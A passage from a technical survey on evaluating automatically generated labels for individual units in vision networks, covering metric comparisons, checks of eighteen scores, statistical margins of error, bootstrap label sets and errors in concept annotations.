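| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has the highest AUC on four of the six networks, but it chooses its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect scores best on MAD for five of the six.

MILAN scores close to chance, although its labels match human descriptions better than network dissection's do. Some of its labels, such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", are hard to draw, so a low score may mean either that the label is wrong or that the generator could not illustrate it. Kopf and colleagues reply that a good label should be easy for people to understand, so a failure to illustrate an abstract label is partly a flaw in the label. This argument is fair for "nothing" but weaker for "white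 areas", which may be exactly what a unit responds to.

Every method scored lower in the early layers of the ResNet-18, most clearly on MAD. Kopf and colleagues looked at synthetic images optimized to activate some of these units. The images showed simple patterns, but the labels usually named more complex things. The generator's difficulty with abstract prompts may contribute to the low scores here too.

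They also repeated the comparison on only the 27 units that FALCON would normally label. FALCON still scored below CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, so the choice of units does not fully explain its poor result on random units.

A label that scores well on generated images may not fit real ones well. *LINE* has a language model propose a concept, generates five images of it, and scores the concept by the unit's average activation on them. After ten rounds and an attempt at a broader summary, it returns the best-scoring concept. In CoSy's test, its labels had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.97 on six networks, compared with 0.74 to 0.90 for CLIP-Dissect. But CoSy also uses generated images, which gives *LINE* an advantage.

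*LINE* also reports the correlation between each unit's activations and SigLIP's similarity scores on real images. On the two networks trained on Places365, Describe-and-Dissect had slightly higher correlations (0.064 and 0.057, against 0.051 and 0.036), even though its AUCs were about 0.1 lower. All of these correlations are very low. Bouanani and colleagues also report a SigLIP-based score on real images alongside their scores on generated ones, which makes disagreements between the two easier to notice.

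### Eighteen scores, two checks

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests the scores themselves by checking whether they fall when a good label is made worse. The first check removes half of the concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, as when "pet" becomes "dog". The second doubles the number of labels by adding new ones to random images, which makes the concept too broad. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in each check, both on real vision and language units and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

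Rare concepts are the main reason that scores fail. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 50 zebra photographs among 50,000 images. Removing half of the "zebra" labels leaves 25, and doubling them gives 100:

| Score | Right labels | 25 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
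| AUC, predicting activation from the label | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| AUC, predicting the label from activation | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |

Accuracy is the share of images on which the label and the unit agree. They agree on tens of thousands of photographs without zebras, so 50 wrong labels barely change the score. AUC has the same problem in one direction or the other, because it compares each image of one kind with a huge number of the other kind. IoU leaves out images that neither activate the unit nor have the label, so it falls by half however rare the concept is. In the simulations, when a concept is present in at least 10% of images, the extra labels noticeably affect every score except recall.

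On real units, the score fell for the following share of units:

| Score | Labels removed | Labels added | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Weighted PMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
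| AUC, predicting activation from the label | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| AUC, predicting the label from activation | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all cutoffs on the concept's probability. F1 and IoU rank labels in the same order because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

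IoU, the score that network dissection used in 2017, therefore passes, while many of the scores that researchers adopted for free-text labels fail. This doesn't make network dissection's labels better, since they are limited to concepts that have masks. Passing is also only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations stops it from reliably picking the right concept, even though the next layer could easily cancel that constant. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the average first. It was also the best of the 18 scores at picking the right concept for units with known answers.

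Weighted PMI is borderline because its result depends on its settings. With a small λ, it does not penalize overly broad labels. MILAN uses a λ of 0.2, which fits the complaint that its labels are too generic.

Correlation fails as a test of a label when half of the images are the ones that activate the unit most and the rest are random, which is how OpenAI scored its simulations of neurons. The paper's version of this design uses 25 images of each kind. If one image in a thousand shows the concept without activating the unit, the 25 random images have only about a 2.5% chance of including one. The score therefore rarely penalizes a label for such images and behaves much like recall.

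Tests with generated images can miss that a label is too narrow. CoSy counts the 50 generated images as showing the concept and all control photographs as not showing it. For the label "airplane", the 100 photographs in ImageNet's two airplane validation classes therefore count as images without airplanes. Because of such missing labels, the test needs a score that they hardly affect. AUC as CoSy uses it and MAD both meet this need, but for the same reason neither can penalize a label that is too narrow. A generated dog activates the unit that responds to pets as reliably as a generated pet does, so "dog" would score as well as "pet". For the unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, "dog faces" alone could get a perfect AUC.

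*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests combining two tests that require few resources and have opposite weaknesses. Testing the unit on generated images can measure precision, and having people rate the images that activate it most strongly can measure recall. Their harmonic mean, F1, is then 0.8 for "dog", 0.67 for "animal" and 1 for "pet". Huang and colleagues did something similar for language-model neurons, with a language model in place of the human raters.

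Real mistakes may not be random subsets or supersets of the right label, so the paper repeated the checks with broader and narrower categories from WordNet. Some percentages changed a good deal. For example, the share of units for which the first type of AUC detected a label that was too broad rose from 17% to 52%. But that score still failed, and correlation, IoU, F1 and AUPRC still passed.

### How far the probing images can mislead

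Even a sound score is an estimate from a limited number of images. The margin of error that Yan and colleagues derive for accuracy, √[log(2|C|/δ) / (2n)], also applies to other scores, but with a smaller n. For IoU, n is the number of images that activate the unit, show the concept, or both, since the others don't affect the score. For AUC, n is the number of images multiplied by ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of images that show the concept.

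With 20,000 concepts and 95% confidence, log(2 × 20,000 / 0.05) is about 13.6. For accuracy on 10,000 images, the margin is √(13.6 / 20,000), or 0.026. For IoU with 100 relevant images, it is √(13.6 / 200), or 0.26. The next table compares this list with Broden's much shorter one:

| Score and images | 20,000 concepts | 1,197 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 10,000 images | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| IoU, 100 relevant images | 0.26 | 0.23 |
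| AUC, 10,000 images, concept in 0.1% of them | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The length of the list again makes little difference, but having 100 relevant images instead of 10,000 makes the margin ten times as wide. An open vocabulary therefore widens the margin mainly by including rare concepts.

The bound also implies that the chosen label's true score is at most two margins below that of the best label on the list. For IoU with 100 relevant images, two margins is 0.52, which is too large to be useful for units whose best IoU is around 0.1. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take about 17,000 relevant images, or 1.7 million photographs in total if only 1% are relevant to a unit and its label. These worst-case figures ignore similarities between concepts, so actual errors are probably smaller. In simulations with a concept present in 0.1% of images, AUC was much less reliable than IoU, as the formula predicts.

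Accuracy has the narrowest margin, but it is one of the scores that fail both checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. In the zebra example, the right label and one twice as broad differ in accuracy by 0.001, far less than the margin of 0.026. A narrow margin means that the measured score is close to the true score, but even the true score may be a poor test of the label.

### Sets of labels instead of one

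Yan and colleagues also propose reporting several candidate labels when the data don't determine a single one. Their procedure, Bootstrap Explanation, labels the unit 100 times, each time with a resampled probing set, as in their stability test. It then collects labels, starting with the most frequent, until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. The resulting list has only one label if the unit's label is stable, and more if the unit is unclear.

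In a comparison of architectures, they measured how many labels it took on average to cover 90% of the runs:

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Network dissection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 5.6 | 7.0 |

Stability alone is not a virtue, though. A method that labeled every unit "depictions" would always return a set of one.

The repeated runs are fairly fast because the networks process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect with Broden's list, computing the activations took 212 seconds and the 100 runs added 65. With 20,000 words, the activations took 278 seconds and the runs added 349, more than doubling the total time.

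Yan and colleagues prove that the set probably contains the right label, assuming that the label is on the list and its true score exceeds every other label's by some gap Δ. If the right label is missing from a set that covers 95 of 100 runs, it can have won at most five, which is very unlikely if it usually wins.

For accuracy, the bound on the chance that a single run picks a wrong label is

2|C| · exp(−nΔ²/2)

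With 20,000 words and 10,000 images, this bound is 0.15 for a gap of 0.05. For a gap of 0.02 it exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Two labels that each apply to 1% of the images can't differ in accuracy by more than 0.02, and near-synonyms such as "slogan" and "signage" may differ by much less. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the long word lists that make CLIP-Dissect useful. Yan and colleagues derive no such formula for CLIP-Dissect's own score, a form of PMI, and only observe in experiments that its error shrinks at a similar rate as the number of images grows.

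The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, although they all draw on the same original images. If those images include no empty lakes, neither will any of the new probing sets, and "kayaking" could be chosen in every run for a unit that responds to water.

### Errors in the concept labels

None of these bounds covers errors in the model used to identify which images show a concept, such as CLIP's confusion of blue with "underwater". A larger probing set would only measure more precisely how well the unit matches CLIP's inaccurate version of the concept, and the label would still be stable under the bootstrap because CLIP makes the same error in every run.

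A different source of concept labels can reveal such errors, but only if it doesn't share them. SigLIP was trained on image-text pairs, as CLIP was, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between CLIP and people. People aren't always reliable either, since human annotators made the same "underwater" mistake.

In medicine, the images may be the source of the error. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a unit that appears to detect lung opacity but responds to a hospital's markings on the image. If most X-rays with opacity come from that hospital, the label "lung opacity" could score well even with perfectly accurate concept labels. More X-rays from the same collection would only make the score look more certain. To find the error, someone would have to test the unit on X-rays from other hospitals or edit out the markings.
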